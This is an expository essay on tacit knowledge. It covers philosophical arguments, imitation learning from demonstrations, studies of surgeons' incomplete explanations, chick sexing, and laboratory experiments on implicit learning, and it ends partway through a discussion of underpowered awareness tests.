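# Tacit knowledge in human expertise, and whether machines need human concepts to learn it from demonstrations

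## Tacit knowledge, demonstration and representation

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, put fully into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most adults who ride would rather show a child how to do it than explain it, and instructions such as "keep pedalling, look ahead" don't stop the child from falling off. Explicit knowledge is knowledge stated in words, formulas or instructions that another person can follow, as in a recipe or a bus timetable. Philosophers have argued about where to draw the line between the two since the 1940s. The question has since become relevant to engineering, because programmers can train machines on records of skilled performances without the performers having to explain what they did.

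One question is how much of what people know about practical tasks, and about dealing with one another, is tacit like the cyclist's balance. Another is whether a machine that learns such knowledge by copying people must use the same categories they do, such as kerbs, gaps in the traffic and drivers who have seen you. The second question matters more if much of this knowledge is tacit, because programmers can't write rules for a skill that no one can put into words.

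### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966) pointed out that a person can cycle or swim well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he does it. A formula can describe how a cyclist balances. A rider who tips by an angle *a* at speed *v* must steer into a curve on that side whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. Gravity sets the constant, so a cyclist leaning by about six degrees needs a curve with a radius of roughly 25 metres at 5 metres a second, and roughly 100 metres at twice that speed. Polanyi argued that memorizing this formula does not help a learner stay upright.

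Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A person who first uses a stick to feel the way in the dark notices jolts against the palm. With practice, the jolts fade from notice and the person feels the object at the far end of the stick. The person still relies on the jolts, but now attends *from* them *to* the object. Polanyi called awareness of the jolts subsidiary and awareness of the object focal, and he held that people often cannot identify the things of which they are only subsidiarily aware. Concentrating on those things does not always help, since a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself.

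Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to explain all of it, because the pupil has to discover the essential part by his own effort and afterwards cannot put it into words either. Medical students, for example, struggle for weeks to see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, even with a teacher beside them who sees those shapes at once.

Polanyi went further and claimed that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". On this view, applying any instruction requires some skill. Someone who has memorized a driving manual but never seen a car still has to work out which object is the clutch and what counts as pressing it gently.

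### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He distinguished knowing *that* something is the case, which is knowledge of a fact, from knowing *how* to do something, which is an ability. He argued against the view, which he called intellectualism, that this ability consists of knowing facts. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them on demand, but still plays stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

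Behind the example stands a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of it from three premises:

1. Whoever does something employs knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

According to the premises, a cyclist who brakes for a red light must contemplate some truth about braking. But contemplating is also something she does, so it too requires know-how, which means she must know a second proposition and contemplate that one as well. This series has no end, so she would never brake. Since cyclists do brake, Ryle's followers conclude that the second premise is false.

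Intellectualists usually attack the other two premises. Carl Ginet observed that people can show they know that turning the knob opens a door just by turning it, without considering any proposition, which refutes the third premise. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson restricted the first premise to intentional actions, and contemplating a fact need not be intentional. Stanley later proposed that automatic mechanisms stop the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* replies that stopping it this way leaves no adequate account of skilled action. Ryle's argument seems decisive against the view that skill consists of reciting rules to oneself, but whether it succeeds against subtler forms of intellectualism is unsettled.

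That dispute matters less to the question of how much people can tell than its length suggests, because both camps can agree that telling is not enough to pass on a skill. Suppose an instructor points at someone in the pool and truthfully tells a non-swimmer, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The non-swimmer now knows a fact about how to swim but still cannot swim. Many intellectualists answer that the swimmer knows the same fact in a distinctively practical way, and some add that one should not expect knowledge held in this way to pass from person to person by testimony.

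Unlike Polanyi, Ryle thought it always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he considered stating them a separate accomplishment from having the skill. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) compared people who can use a concept but cannot give the rules for its use to villagers who know their way about the parish but cannot read a map of it. The comparison is consistent with someone else being able to state those rules.

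If every rule needs some unstated skill to apply it, then no body of knowledge is fully explicit. But the unstated part could be small in accountancy and very large in surgery. Neither philosopher's argument establishes how large it is, so we have to find out by observing particular skills.

### Unsaid, hard to say, unsayable

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* asks whether Polanyi's slogan that "we can know more than we can tell" means that we cannot tell at any one moment or that we can never tell. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, answers by dividing tacit knowledge according to what prevents people from stating it.

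Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but has not been, perhaps because the expert is keeping it secret or does not realise that the learner needs it. For example, a cycling teacher may never mention that wet leaves are slippery, though she could explain this if asked. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. The rider cannot describe it, but scientists in principle can, and the balance formula is a start. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Collins gives the example of a martial artist who could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat. The community of people who practise the art decides which moves are right, and it would not accept this one. Collins thinks that nobody can at present foresee how to make collective tacit knowledge explicit, though he allows that a genius may manage it tomorrow. He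 also thinks that machines lack it.

The kinds of tacit knowledge mostly occur together. The publisher's summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference describes cycling as partly somatic and partly collective. Balance is a bodily skill, while understanding what a driver means by a wave at a junction depends on where one lives. The kinds also feel the same to learners, who in each case have to spend time with someone who has the knowledge, as Collins first noticed among scientists trying to build a laser. So when a skill passes only through personal contact, that fact alone does not show which kind of tacit knowledge made the contact necessary.

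Collins had remarked that a robot with much faster reactions than a human might be able to ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, so that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's ability does not change what a human cyclist knows, and that Collins has therefore classified tasks rather than knowledge. The criticism seems right as far as people are concerned, but an engineer may care much more about the task than about the cyclist. It is best to ask separately whether the performer can put the knowledge into words and whether anyone can.

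With that in hand, three findings that studies of expertise often run together come apart.

When an expert leaves a step out of an interview or a manual, this shows only that the step went unsaid on that occasion. A better interviewer might have drawn it out.

Tacit knowledge is hard for the performer to put into words, and attempts to do so produce partial or false accounts. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson, ball players believe that they track a ball throughout its flight, but they actually shift their gaze ahead of it. Researchers can still describe what the players' eyes do.

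To claim that something cannot be said is to claim that no possible speaker could say it, given any amount of time and any instrument. An expert's failure to explain a skill in an interview cannot establish this. The claim needs an argument about why words must fail, and even then much depends on what counts as saying. Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his method and announce, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw". The boxer has told us his method if pointing at a performance counts as saying, but almost nothing if only words count.

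### Learning from the performance itself

Engineers who want the boxer's skill can work from the boxer's performance and ignore the boxer's words. Learning from demonstration means acquiring a skill from records of someone performing it, instead of from stated rules. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) surveys the field, which is also commonly called imitation learning. In the basic case, the record is a set of pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is the state, or situation, the demonstrator faced and *a* is the action the demonstrator took. The learner has to use these pairs to form a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each possible action) in every situation.

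The survey mentions a vehicle that can turn left or right at a crossroads, where the learner receives only the expert's choice, "turn right". A cyclist on her way home might face the same choice on twenty recorded evenings. She turns right every time, onto a road that takes 8 minutes and has no lorries. The left-hand road takes 5 minutes, but she would meet ten lorries on it.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. It chooses the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(*a*|*s*) over all recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a*. In the cyclist's case, this means giving "right" a probability of 1 at this crossroads, which matches what the cyclist did on all twenty evenings. "Always turn right" and "turn away from the lorries" fit those evenings equally well, but they lead to different turns once roadworks send the lorries down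 the right-hand road. Which rule the clone then follows depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. If the recorded situations don't include the lorries, the clone can only turn right.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour, then acts on those goals. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as one between asking "how" the expert acts and asking "why". The learner looks for a reward function, a way of scoring outcomes, that gives the demonstrator's choices the highest scores. Suppose it assumes that the cyclist loses one point per minute and *k* points per lorry. She loses 8 points by turning right and 5 + 10*k* by turning left, so her habit of turning right makes sense if *k* is greater than 0.3. These records don't show whether *k* is 0.4 or 40,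 but both values lead to the same choice once the lorries have moved to the right-hand route. Turning left now loses 5 points and turning right loses 8 + 10*k*, so the learner turns left, even though none of the demonstrations showed a left turn.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis credit the method with better generalisation (what a learner does in situations it was not shown) for this sort of reason. That advantage depends on having guessed the right kind of goal. Suppose the right-hand road has a bakery, and the learner considers only travel time and bakeries. A cyclist who would give up more than 3 minutes to pass the bakery would also have turned right on all twenty evenings, and a learner that settles on this explanation will ride among the lorries to reach a bakery.

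### Representations, and whose concepts they are

Both methods depended on what the learner noticed. A representation is how a person or machine internally encodes a situation, including which situations it treats as alike. A machine that encodes the crossroads as map coordinates treats the evening of the roadworks like the other twenty, while one that encodes each road by its traffic treats that evening as different. Before the roadworks, nobody could have told the two machines apart by watching them. A representation is human-like to the degree that it groups and separates things as people do.

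There is some reason to expect machines to differ from people here. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese proposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that representing a task practically means breaking it down into the smallest operations that the system can execute. These operations involve muscles for a cyclist and motors for a robot, so if Pavese is right, the two could ride equally well without ever representing riding in the same way.

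A system may use a human concept as its own, or it may only predict the judgements that people make with that concept. An anthropologist can learn to predict, with almost no errors, which foods a community will call unclean and still eat those foods at home, because she treats the category as a fact about other people. Similarly, a machine might predict very accurately which manoeuvres people will call rude, but choose its own manoeuvres by some other standard. The concept is the machine's own, in the sense meant here, if the machine uses it to sort situations and decide what to do. This criterion concerns only the concept's role, and leaves open whether the machine has a mind.

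Good results do not show which of the two is present. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* compares a skilled typist, who knows where the keys are without looking, with a beginner, who has to search for them, and a robot, which according to the paper knows nothing. All three can produce the same page. The philosopher Katherine Hawley gives a similar example about a person. Susie smokes to annoy Joe, but what annoys him is her unconscious tapping on the cigarette packet. She succeeds whenever she tries, though she is mistaken about how she does it.

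### Four claims in one

People who say that a machine needs human-like representations to learn from demonstrations may mean any of four things. They may mean that the machine needs such representations:

1. to match the demonstrator in familiar situations, such as an ordinary evening at the crossroads;
2. to act as the demonstrator would in new situations, such as the evening of the roadworks;
3. to learn from few demonstrations, so that twenty evenings are enough and the machine does not need twenty thousand;
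4. to avoid errors that people would find serious, since a machine can agree with the cyclist at 999 junctions out of 1,000 and ride under a lorry at the last.

Each of the four claims is about what is necessary. A single machine that did the thing in question while grouping the world in a way unlike ours would refute the claim, whereas any number of successful machines with human-like representations would not prove it. Each claim can also be true or false independently of the others. For example, a list of the twenty evenings, with "right" written beside each, reproduces everything the cyclist did on them without grouping anything. This counts against the first claim, at least where situations repeat exactly, but it doesn't affect the other three, because the list has no entry for the twenty-first evening.

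## What experts leave out when they explain

Researchers can estimate how much an expert leaves unsaid by recording the expert's explanation of a task and counting the missing steps. This requires a complete list of the steps, which nobody has written for most skills. Researchers who study surgeons usually build the list by cognitive task analysis, a form of structured interviewing. The interviewer goes through the procedure with the expert, sometimes using a film of it, and asks what order the steps come in, where she had a choice, why she chose as she did, and what can go wrong. A trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise.

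### Three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons whose department regarded them as outstanding teachers. Each surgeon taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who had little experience of the procedure and were only watching. The researchers asked the surgeons to think out loud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. The lead researcher then interviewed each surgeon about the film and used the interviews to write a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions. Finally, the team checked the lesson transcripts to see which items the surgeons had mentioned.

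| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A surgeon who tells a pupil to get the scope past the splenic flexure, a sharp bend near the spleen, has said what to do. She gets credit for "how" only if she also explains how to get the scope round the bend. Surgeon C mentioned half of the 26 steps but explained how to perform only about 7.

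Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice. They argue that experienced surgeons come to perform the steps without attending to them, and so lose conscious access to them. This is plausible for some items on the lists, such as judging how hard one can push without causing harm, but hard to believe for others. The checklist also includes obtaining the patient's consent and making sure that the equipment works, and a surgeon who doesn't mention these while steering a scope could surely still describe them. Some of the decisions also arise only with certain patients, and the researchers filmed each surgeon only once. If the patient has no growths, for example, the surgeon doesn't have to choose between two kinds of wire loop for removing them.

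### Where the checklists came from

Sullivan and colleagues wrote their lists from interviews with the same three surgeons whose lessons they scored, so every item is something that at least one of the three could describe. If all three performed a step that none of them could describe, it would be missing from the list, and leaving it out of their lessons wouldn't lower their scores. But a step that only surgeon A performs would count against B and C. The first problem makes the lessons look more complete than they were and the second makes them look less complete, and we can't tell from the scores which effect is larger.

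The study also has smaller weaknesses. A single analyst did the work, so nobody knows whether a second analyst would have produced the same lists. The researchers found no published standard for colonoscopy to compare their lists with. The article also gives the length of the list of decisions as 14 items in some places and 16 in others.

Clark and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, reported omissions on a similar scale. They interviewed ten trauma surgeons separately about how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh's main artery. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the decision steps. Cognitive task analysis produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than either unaided recall or recall during a simulation.

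But only one of the ten surgeons received the cognitive task analysis, so the comparison can't show whether the method made the difference or that surgeon was unusually articulate. The method would also have had an advantage if the scorers based their standard for a complete description on the same type of interview, as Sullivan and colleagues did.

A later study at the University of Southern California, where Sullivan and colleagues had also worked, dealt with part of this problem. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the front of the neck to open an airway. The researchers interviewed three other surgeons before finalizing a list of 46 items, so the list no longer depended only on the people it was used to judge. The teachers still omitted an average of 71% of the 14 items of clinical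 knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

In the same study's interviews, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items before prompting and 31 after it. So they could state about eleven items that they had not thought to mention. It is less clear why they omitted the remaining fifteen or so. Someone must have been able to describe those items, or they would not be on the list. A surgeon who omitted one may perform the step without noticing it, or may operate in a different way.

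To find out which, researchers would have to score what the surgeon does as well as what she says, but the omission percentages in all three studies come from comparing one description with another. A film of the operation would show the step whether or not she mentioned it, which is part of the appeal of training surgical robots on recordings.

### Asking more than one expert

Experts do not all leave out the same things, so a researcher can recover more by questioning several of them. Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that two to five experts are enough. They also cite Chao and Salvendy (1994), who measured how the percentage of procedural knowledge acquired for diagnosis, debugging and interpretation tasks grows with the number of experts questioned.

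Simple arithmetic shows why the number matters. Suppose that each expert mentions 40% of the steps and that one expert's omissions have nothing to do with another's. The chance that *n* experts all leave out a given step is 0.6 to the power *n*, so together they mention a share of

1 − 0.6ⁿ

of the steps. This gives 64% for two experts, 78% for three and 92% for five. Real experts will probably do worse, because they trained in similar ways and tend to find the same things obvious. If there are some steps that no expert ever mentions, say 30% of the total, then coverage can never pass 70% however many people the researcher asks.

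It would be useful to know how close real skills come to each of these cases. If coverage keeps climbing towards 100% as more experts are interviewed, then some experts mention the steps that others leave out, and the remedy is to interview more of them. If coverage levels off early, the experts all leave out some of the same steps. But a researcher who builds the list of steps from the experts' own interviews will always see coverage reach 100%, because steps that every expert omits never get onto the list. Finding those steps takes another source, such as close observation of the performance.

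### Teaching from the interviews

If cognitive task analysis recovers knowledge that ordinary lessons lack, people who learn from its results should do better. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. It pooled the randomised trials that compared this training with conventional teaching and expressed the gains as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores within the groups.

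The difference was 1.36 for knowledge of the procedure (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05) and 2.06 for technical performance among surgical trainees (1.17 to 2.96). Both effects are very large for any kind of teaching. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 2.06 puts the average trainee from the new course above about 98% of those who had conventional training.

Medical students did not clearly benefit. In two trials that recruited only students, those taught using cognitive task analysis performed no better than the others, at a cricothyrotomy in one trial and at removing a gallbladder in the other. Two trials are limited evidence, but Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use this kind of instruction. That would fit Polanyi's point about the driving manual, since a student who has never held the instruments has little experience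 to relate the instructions to.

The gains may also be overstated. Edwards and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias as of some concern, partly because the trials' protocols were unavailable, so readers could not check whether the researchers had reported every outcome they planned to measure. Most trials tested people on simulators or models. Only one, on inserting a catheter into a large vein, reported outcomes directly related to patients' care. It recorded no complications in the group trained by the new method and two in the other group, which is too few to mean much.

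The more serious difficulty is identifying what caused the improvement. Feldon and Stowe argue in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies confounded the source of the content with the design of the instruction. A team that spends weeks interviewing surgeons will usually write a carefully organised course, with the steps in order and the decisions marked, while the control group gets the hospital's usual teaching. Trainees might then do better because the course includes steps that surgeons usually leave out, or because it is better designed. To isolate the first cause, a researcher would have to give both groups lessons that differ only in whether they include the recovered steps.

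The same doubt applies to the estimate in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* (Clark, 2014) that learning improves by an average of 45% compared with current methods of task analysis. Clark also co-authored the colonoscopy study, and an estimate from someone with less stake in the method would be more convincing. These courses do seem to help surgical trainees, but it is unclear how much of the help comes from knowledge that experts had left unsaid.

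### Whether experts can report their own thinking

Besides saying too little, experts may say things that are false. Cognitive task analysis relies on experts to report, with enough prompting, the decisions they really make, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about when people can do this.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often work out a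 sensible reason for it, much as a bystander would, and sincerely report that reason without having observed their own minds.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, most fully in their book *Protocol Analysis* (1984), by distinguishing two kinds. In the first, people say aloud whatever is passing through their minds while they work on a problem. Ericsson and Simon argued that this reports what the person is already attending to and leaves the course of the thinking largely unchanged, though it may slow it down. In the second, people explain why they did something, or describe afterwards how they did it. This makes them search their memories or fill gaps by inference, and Ericsson and Simon agreed that the answers can be wrong. They thought much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from reports of the second kind.

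The two positions differ less than they seem to. People thinking aloud can report only what they attend to, so if practice has removed a step from their attention, even an honest commentary will leave it out. A researcher who wants the missing step has to ask about it later, and people then start to make up plausible reasons.

Either account gives reason to doubt the reports of the surgeons in Sullivan and colleagues' study. The surgeons were explaining to pupils while they thought aloud, and the interviews that produced the checklists took place afterwards and asked about their decisions. Some items on the checklists could be steps that the surgeons inferred they must be taking. Agreement among several experts would not rule this out, since they may all have learned the same textbook description of what they do.

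A better check is to turn the expert's account into an instruction and see whether a beginner who follows it performs more like the expert.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, made this check on a skill reputed to be inexplicable. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feeding them, but combs and other visible signs of sex take about a month to appear. A professional sexer spreads the chick's vent open with the thumbs and a forefinger and examines a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. Professionals sort around 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% of them right. Biederman, a vision psychologist, had tried and failed, on and off for almost two decades, to see the difference between the sexes in a set of published photographs.

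Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each photograph of a chick's genitals. When they compared the circled areas, they noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of this contrast, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes. Some sexers already put part of the contrast into words by describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", but this was little use to an outsider who did not know which of the many folds and lumps they meant.

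To test the rule, the researchers recruited 36 students and university staff who knew nothing about sexing chicks. All judged 18 photographs, nine of each sex, without learning which answers were right. About half then spent a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shapes to look for, and judged the same photographs again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Those who took the test twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%, so a second look at the pictures did not explain the improvement. Five professional sexers averaging 24 years of full-time work scored 72%.

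Biederman and Shiffrar put more weight on which pictures people got wrong. For each photograph, they calculated the proportion of people in each group who judged it correctly, then correlated these proportions between groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that difficulty for one group rose in step with difficulty for the other, and 0 would mean no such relation. The correlation between novices and professionals was .21 before instruction and .82 afterwards. After a minute of reading, the novices' mistakes followed much of the professionals' pattern, as one would expect if the professionals were also judging by the shape of the bead.

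Two features of the study weaken the result somewhat. The researchers worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, so it might work less well on new ones. They also gave the sheet to everyone at one university and nobody at the other, instead of assigning people at random. Neither seems likely to explain a jump of more than 20 percentage points together with a change in the pattern of errors.

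These results don't show that the novices had overtaken the professionals, because the photographs came from a researcher who had chosen them to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how often its type occurred in a sample of 10,000 chicks, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84.1%, and they never misjudged the most common types. The instructed novices' expected accuracy was still higher, at 89.8%.

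The use of photographs instead of live birds probably explains the rest of the gap between 84% and the 98% or more that professionals usually achieve. None of the sexers could remember seeing a picture of a chick's genitals before. With a live bird, they can squeeze and release the bead and watch how its shape changes. In one photograph, a female's hollow bead appeared to bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male. The novices also hadn't learned to handle a chick, which takes dexterity, so they weren't ready to work in a hatchery.

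The minute of instruction left out knowledge that also mattered commercially. One hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers 1 cent for each bird they sorted correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who got 99 birds right out of 100 earned 64 cents, and one who got 98 right earned 28 cents. Someone who was right 90% of the time, roughly what the instructed novices would manage with typical pictures, would have owed the hatchery $2.60 for every 100 birds.

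The professionals said they needed only two or three months to reach 95% accuracy, but several years to learn all the rare types. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. The professionals learned the types by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Biederman and Shiffrar think that the simple rule fails for some of these types and that sexers recognise them individually. They suggest that an album of labelled pictures might teach the rare types much faster, but they did not test this.

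Chicken sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, compares them with chess masters who just "see" the right move, and with birdwatchers who recognise a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its jizz. He argues that such judgements depend on particular features even when they feel like a single impression. Skilled readers, for example, believe they take in whole words at a glance. Yet when asked whether the next word is a flower and then shown "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often say yes. This suggests that they turn the letters into sounds without realising it.

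Horsey also describes a crowd of birdwatchers looking at a distant wader whose jizz none of them recognised. When it came close, it turned out to be a member of a very common species, but it had lost its tail. The tail had evidently contributed to the species' usual jizz.

Horsey argues that people pick up a cue unconsciously only after something has directed their attention to it. That would explain why farmers kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to sex day-old chicks, and why the skill spread quickly after Japanese researchers learned where to look in the 1920s. His argument rests mostly on analogy with other skills, but Carlson's circles fit it well. The novices needed to know where to look, and an expert could show them by pointing even though he had never written down the rule.

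The skills whose cues have been found are a biased sample, though. A cue that no one has found can't appear on a surgeon's checklist or a novice's instruction sheet, so the knowledge that studies of this kind recover will always look as if it can be put into words, and the studies give no estimate of how much knowledge they miss. One chick sexer quoted by Horsey remembered a colleague telling him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". The colleague may have been using a cue that a patient researcher could still find, or several faint ones at once, and asking him again would probably not settle which.

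## Laboratory tests of learning without awareness

Psychologists have no complete list of what a surgeon or a chick sexer knows, but they can make up new rules for volunteers to pick up. They then know everything there was to learn, and can compare what volunteers do with what they can report. Psychologists call it implicit learning when someone picks up a regularity without trying to and without being aware of it. Much of the evidence comes from variations on three experiments.

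### Artificial grammars

The American psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" in *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967). Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues write in *Implicit learning* that Arthur Reber meant the experiments as a laboratory analogue of learning a language.

Arthur Reber generated strings of letters with a finite-state grammar, which works like a railway map with a letter on each stretch of track. A string is grammatical if some journey from the entrance to the exit spells it. In a small invented example, a track marked M leads from the entrance to a north station, and a track marked V leads to a south station. A traveller at the north station can go round a loop marked T any number of times before leaving by a track marked V. At the south station, the loop is marked X and the track out is marked T. Both routes end with a track marked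 R. The grammar therefore produces MVR, MTVR, MTTVR and so on by the northern route, and VTR, VXTR, VXXTR and so on by the southern one.

Reber's volunteers memorised strings from a more complicated grammar, without being told that the strings followed rules. He then told them that there were rules, without explaining them, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but could say very little about how the strings were made. Reber concluded that they had learned the structure of the grammar unconsciously.

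### The sugar factory

In the experiments that Berry and Broadbent (1984) describe in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, volunteers had to control a system instead of judging strings. One of the systems was a simulated sugar factory. Each month the volunteer chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory made, and tried to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. The computer used a formula that the volunteer did not know:

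output = 2 × workers − last month's output + chance

Output is in thousands of tons, workers are in hundreds, and chance adds −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the factory made 6,000 tons last month and the manager now employs 900 workers. Leaving chance aside, output rises to 12,000 tons. If she keeps the same 900 workers, output drops back to 6,000 tons the month after and keeps alternating between the two amounts.

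With practice, people got significantly better at controlling the system, but no better at answering written questions about it. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked.

In *Insight without Awareness* (1989), William Stanley and colleagues tested whether people's explanations of a task helped beginners, as Biederman and Shiffrar had done with chick sexers. The explanations helped somewhat, but the people who gave them had become good at the task well before they could explain it usefully.

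### Following a light

In the serial reaction time task, a light comes on in one of several positions and the volunteer presses the matching key as fast as possible. Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced it in *Attentional Requirements of Learning* (1987), using four positions and an order that repeated every ten lights. With practice, people responded much faster than others who saw the lights in random order. Researchers can also switch a practised volunteer to a new order. If he slows down, he must have learned something about the old order, not just become quicker at pressing keys.

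Most of Nissen and Bullemer's healthy volunteers noticed the repetition. Patients with amnesia also became faster, though, and they did not notice it.

Amnesia provides some of the best evidence that people can learn without conscious memory. *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory* (Reber, 2013) reviews this evidence, beginning with H.M., who still improved at some tasks with practice after brain surgery left him unable to form lasting new memories of facts and events. No one has found the reverse case, in which brain damage abolishes all implicit learning but spares conscious memory. Reber therefore doubts that implicit learning has its own system, and thinks that circuits throughout the brain adapt to whatever they process repeatedly. But a patient who can't remember yesterday's training might still notice a pattern while performing the task, so his forgetting the training doesn't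 show that he is unaware of what he learned.

### What an awareness test has to do

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two requirements for calling learning unconscious.

The awareness test must cover the information people use to perform the task. Someone might run the sugar factory by remembering that 800 workers did well the last time output was low. He would fail any question about the formula, but only because he never used it. A good manager may also have seen less of how the factory behaves than a bad one. If she keeps output near 9,000 tons, she rarely sees the unusual combinations of workforce and output covered by a questionnaire, while a manager whose output swings between extremes sees most of them.

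The awareness test must also be as sensitive as the measure of performance. People answering an open question tend to leave out anything they are unsure of or have half forgotten, though they might pick the right answer from a list. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, noticed that researchers who think some knowledge remains inaccessible to consciousness, such as Arthur Reber, typically ask people to describe what they know, while researchers who disagree typically ask people to recognise it.

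Shanks and St. John reviewed the main kinds of experiment against these requirements and concluded that "unconscious learning has not been satisfactorily established in any of these areas", as quoted in Discover's *Evidence for "Unconscious Learning" Questioned*.

### Letter pairs that pass for rules

Artificial grammars show why it matters to ask about the right information. The invented grammar above uses five letters, which can form 25 pairs, but only ten occur: MV, MT, TT, TV, TR, VR, VT, VX, XX and XT. Suppose a volunteer remembers only these pairs. He will reject MXTR because he has never seen MX, and he will accept MTTTVR, even if the string is new to him, because he has seen every pair in it. An observer would think he had learned the grammar. He goes wrong only on strings such as MTR, which no journey on the map can spell even though both pairs are legal.

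His memory doesn't have to be very good. If he accepts every grammatical string and spots an unfamiliar pair in 60% of the ungrammatical ones, he gets 80% right overall, about the same as Reber's volunteers. He can't report any rules when asked because he never learned any.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested whether real volunteers work this way. They trained some people on whole strings and others only on the letter pairs. Excluding strings with an illegal first letter, the two groups judged new strings about equally well. People were also very poor, though still better than chance, at rejecting strings like MTR that put legal pairs in the wrong places. In a further experiment, the researchers asked people which pairs they recognised, and this conscious knowledge appeared to be enough to explain performance on a standard grammar test.

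Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reached a similar result by asking people to judge isolated parts of strings. Those judgements were enough to explain how well the same people classified whole strings, but when asked to describe what they knew in their own words, they left some of it out.

Remembering letter pairs can't explain all of this learning. In later work, Arthur Reber kept the grammar but replaced all the letters, and people still benefited from what they had learned earlier, even though none of the familiar pairs remained. They could still have recognized patterns of repetition. For example, MTTVR and BKKLW both have a double letter in the second and third places. Noticing such a likeness is more abstract than remembering pairs, but it still falls well short of knowing the grammar.

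### How small studies miss awareness

Even a well-chosen question can fail to detect awareness if too few people answer it. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) raises this objection to experiments in which people search a screen for a tilted T among L shapes. Some screens repeat, and people find the T faster on these. When asked afterwards which screens they have seen before, they usually do no better than chance, and researchers have taken this to mean that the learning was unconscious.

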